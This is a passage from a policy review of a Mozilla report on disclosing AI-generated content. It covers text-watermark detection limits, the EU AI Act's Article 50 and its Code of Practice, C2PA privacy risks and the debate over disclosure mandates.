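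Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude translates a person's article, it chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text has the mark. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own releases could end up with an AI mark on them. Like a label, a mark cannot show where a text belongs on the report's scale from raw to fully synthetic.

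A negative result means even less, since the text may be too short, too heavily edited or from a different company's model, and each detector finds only the marks it has the key for. People who run an open model on their own computer can also leave the mark out.

The report's condition that a good detector be available is therefore met for some images, audio and other files, but not yet for text. OpenAI restricts its text detector to institutions that study the technology. Anthropic's is in private preview and open to a wider range of organisations, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Google also makes people apply, and Aaronson complained in late 2025 that it seldom granted access, leaving his fellow professors with no way to check their students' essays.

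Aaronson told Axios in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that OpenAI was wary of a public text detector from the start because attackers could use it too. Publishing the key would also let people put the mark on text that the model never wrote. TextSeal2 offers a compromise by using two keys. A company can publish one so that anyone can run a weaker test, and keep the other for full checks.

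These limits matter more for some uses than others. A teacher checking one essay needs access to the detector and a very low rate of false alarms, and even then many AI essays will go undetected. Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI content a whole platform contains. If a detector finds 60% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and it flags 12.8% of a million posts, then about 20% of the posts have the mark, even though nobody can be sure about any particular one. Developers who filter training data can also tolerate missing some AI text. "Fair" is a reasonable grade for these uses, but it is too generous for text marks as a way for ordinary readers to find out whether a text is AI-generated.

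## The recommendations, their reception and what followed

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh close with twelve recommendations. Broadly, they want lawmakers to favour marks over labels, make disclosure compulsory, keep it from turning into surveillance, test rules before relying on them, and educate the public. The EU has since done some of this, though not necessarily because of the report, as negotiators had agreed the main provision before it came out.

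### Marks first, with working detectors

The report recommends prioritising standardised, tamper-resistant marks and efficient detectors. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh think that marks spare users the work of interpreting labels and would be easier to enforce. They also want widely available, unbiased detectors, a global standard for detection, and research into open-source watermarking, though they recognise that open tools could help people who want to abuse them.

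Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of AI systems to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems generate, in a form that machines can read and detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable (able to work across different companies' tools), robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Systems are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

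The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Article 50 does not prescribe a technique, but companies can follow the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), which the European Commission published on 10 June. Six independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than 180 participants. Signing is voluntary. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign have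 to convince national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

The drafters concluded that in most cases "no single marking technique suffices" to meet all four legal requirements. The Code therefore generally requires two layers of marking, so that a watermark can still identify a file that has lost its metadata.

| Content | Marks required under the Code |
|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files that can hold metadata | Signed metadata and a hidden watermark |
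| Free-form text over 200 tokens | A hidden watermark |
| Shorter free-form text | None |
| Output that cannot leave a closed physical product | One mark |

This resembles the report's conclusion but is narrower, because the four requirements concern how well marks work, not how much harm they prevent. The drafters attribute the point to "scientific reports" without naming any.

A provider may use a different technique, or only one, if it can prove that the result is at least as good. There are no agreed benchmarks for this yet, so for now providers can rely on their own documented tests, which they can largely choose themselves and the authorities may review. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, lists the missing benchmarks among the Code's unresolved issues.

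The rules on detectors are close to the report's recommendations. Signatories must offer a detector for each kind of mark they use, normally for free, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. The main exception is for text watermarks, which are less reliable. Until better methods become standard, a company may restrict its detector for these to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators. Detectors that rely on the content alone, rather than on a mark, are optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough.

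A person with a suspicious picture may still have to try one company's detector after another. To solve this, the Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the options:

- a standard access method that passes each query to the right detector;
- a publicly readable signpost in the content, showing which detector to use;
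- a shared detector that several companies run together;
- another solution that works about as well.

None of this does much about open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. In April 2026, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) urged the drafters to keep a measure on building marks into such models. It acknowledged real doubts about feasibility but warned that without the measure, people who use these models to spread disinformation would face "zero friction". The final Code only encourages companies to put watermarks in the model itself.

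By 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, with some signing both. Midjourney, Adobe and Amazon are not on the list, but Article 50 applies to companies whether or not they sign.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) found adequate marking in only 38% of 50 widely used image generators. Nearly all the test files in the September 2026 audit of platforms carried readable marks, but the audit covered only a few popular tools and took place before the deadline for older systems. Repeating the study of 50 generators now would show much more about whether the law is working.

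### Who has to disclose

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh argue that disclosure must be mandatory because people with bad intentions will otherwise omit marks and labels or apply misleading ones. The argument is weak as it stands, because such people can also ignore a legal duty, as the report concedes when it assesses labels. A mandate makes more sense when it binds the company behind the AI tool, because the tool can mark a picture before a deceiver receives it.

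The report places the main responsibility at the "point of generation", but says that a different company distributing the content should be responsible too. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh's example is a set of explicit fake images of Taylor Swift, which drew 47 million views on X before X suspended the account. This is an odd example for a recommendation about marking, since a mark would not have made the images less explicit. It is a better argument for platforms to find and remove such images quickly, which a mark could help them do.

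EU law divides the work in a similar way. Providers mark the output, and Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The rules are more flexible for artistic, satirical and fictional works, though Garina points out that the Code gives no detailed guidance on what this flexibility should involve.

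Platforms that only host other people's content are generally not deployers, according to the draft guidelines that Garina describes. The AI Act therefore leaves a gap where content is distributed, which the EU's Digital Services Act partly fills. That act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks they create for society and take reasonable measures against them. Its Article 35(1)(k) concerns prominent markings on realistic fakes.

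Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh praise this provision because it covers deceptive content without dictating a technical solution, but they call it a "potential" measure in one chapter and a requirement in another. The law lists it among the measures that a platform may take. That flexibility fits poorly with their demand for mandatory rules. The Code is not much stricter, since it only encourages platforms to preserve the metadata in files that users upload.

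The Code's rules for deployers address some of the weaknesses that the report found in labels. A label must be visible from the first moment of exposure, without a click, and should normally be part of the content itself. This rules out notices shown only at the end and most captions outside the file.

The drafters had less success with content that is only partly synthetic. Their first draft included a common scheme for distinguishing "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, but they later dropped it. WITNESS complained that the second draft still called for separate labels without defining the categories, so two platforms could label the same video differently. The final Code offers one optional icon for fully generated content, another for modified content and a basic one that leads to further information. Deployers still have to decide many borderline cases themselves.

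### Privacy for creators and viewers

Marks on content can reveal too much about the people who made it. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh give the example of software that records every step of an edit in Photoshop. The record would show how synthetic a picture is, but it would also put designers under surveillance and could expose people who prepare political material in secret. The report recommends that lawmakers stop technology companies from tracking people more than meaningful disclosure requires.

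Others have since raised the same objection to C2PA, the standard for signed metadata. *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line* (Goldman, 2025) reports on a review by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit. C2PA data can include the time, location, editing details and links to identity systems, such as government IDs. Creators can mostly choose whether to attach it, but their work may look less trustworthy without it, and TikTok opted its users in automatically.

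The World Privacy Forum also worries about who decides which signatures deserve trust. C2PA relies on lists of approved participants, and a small news outlet or independent journalist missing from them could lose credibility. Large technology companies would in effect become gatekeepers. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh do not make this argument, though their interest in open-source watermarking is consistent with it.

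In July 2026, WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* gave a more detailed warning, using seven imagined cases. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells several of them. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs production software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name even though she has not used AI.

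Leaving out the name may not be enough to protect someone's identity. In another case, a human rights organisation keeps its staff's identities out of footage of war crimes, but the data still shows which software signed the file. A hostile government can work out who was filming because the organisation openly uses that software elsewhere and few others in the region do. Viewers can leave traces too, because checking a picture's C2PA data may send a request to an outside server, depending on the software. The server then has a record of who checked what, when and roughly where.

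Part of the problem is that C2PA identifies signers with X.509 certificates, the type of digital ID that secure websites also use. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that the body that issues such a certificate can always recognise it, so a photographer who signs under a pseudonym is not anonymous to the issuer. This matters less for AI-generated pictures, where the certificate usually belongs to the AI company. One reason for the choice, according to the C2PA (2025) white paper, is that these certificates are well tested and easy to fit into existing systems.

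WITNESS's cases are fictional, so they show how people could be harmed but not how often it happens. The group does not oppose provenance data. At the launch, the lead author, Jacobo Castellanos, called it "a key tool for reclaiming trust", according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, and asked for safeguards.

The EU rules do not require a creator's name. Under the Code, the metadata only has to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The name of the company, the AI system and the time are optional. WITNESS had asked the drafters to keep personal information out by default and to make information about the tools mandatory. The final text partly meets the first request by advising companies to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. It also requires companies to delete uploaded files as soon as a detector has checked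 them.

These limits are reasonable and largely follow the report's advice. They would not have helped the filmmaker, because her trouble came from the default settings of ordinary production software. They also do not bind governments outside the EU. WITNESS warns that, without any change to the C2PA standard, a government could make journalists register their identity before their work can carry valid credentials.

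### Testing rules and technology

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting, especially common in finance, where companies can try out new products. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh object that existing sandboxes mainly help companies comply with the rules and reach the market sooner. They propose using the AI Act's sandboxes to test the rules themselves, including those on deepfakes, with citizens taking part. Lawmakers would then regularly update the law based on the results.

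The EU agreed the duty in Article 50 before testing some of the details. Before the icons became final, researchers tested them with users in several member states. Versions with a word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Code, will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Both steps are useful, but a label that is easy to understand can still do little to change what people believe or share. A trial of the kind the report proposed would have measured that effect before the duty applied.

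The report's larger demand is for "slow AI", under which companies would test their labelling and detection systems before releasing an AI product and could sell it only after dealing with its potential harms. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh do not explain who would decide whether a company had done enough. If the rule applied to every harm they list, it could keep almost any image generator off the market.

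For one kind of harm, the EU has adopted something similar. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools made for this purpose and, as Jarovsky explains, other tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban addresses the Spanish case much better than any label or mark, because it is meant to stop the pictures from being made. Enforcing it will be harder against software that people already have on their own computers.

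The report also strongly recommends educating users, to supplement regulation rather than replace it. Under the Code, providers may choose whether to offer teaching material to the public. WITNESS had wanted more, including training in recognising AI-generated content and campaigns to explain the icons.

Finally, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh call for ways to measure whether technology laws succeed, and for software that helps authorities enforce them. They do not propose any metrics. Counting the files that carry a mark would be easiest, but a high count would not show that fewer people had been deceived by fakes.

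### Reception and the case against mandates

Press coverage in February and March 2024 mostly restated the report's findings, sometimes inaccurately. SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote "poor" where the report said "low". The wider policy debate was about whether governments should require disclosure at all. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued in 2024 that mandatory labelling was neither reasonable nor effective, though it was not replying to Mozilla.

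The two positions overlap, since Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also doubted that labels work. Experiments published since then give the think tank some support on labels, because a law requiring everyone to add them could burden honest users for little benefit.

The case for a mandate is stronger for marks. OpenAI's long delay in marking text suggests that a company has little reason to mark its output first if its rivals can choose not to. A law that binds all of them removes much of that problem, so the report was right here that voluntary disclosure is not enough.

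A mandate for marks can still harm legitimate users. Techdirt points out that many people use AI for good reasons, including some disabled people and people writing in a second language. Their text can get the same mark as text meant to deceive, and a teacher or employer who treats every mark as evidence of cheating would penalise them.
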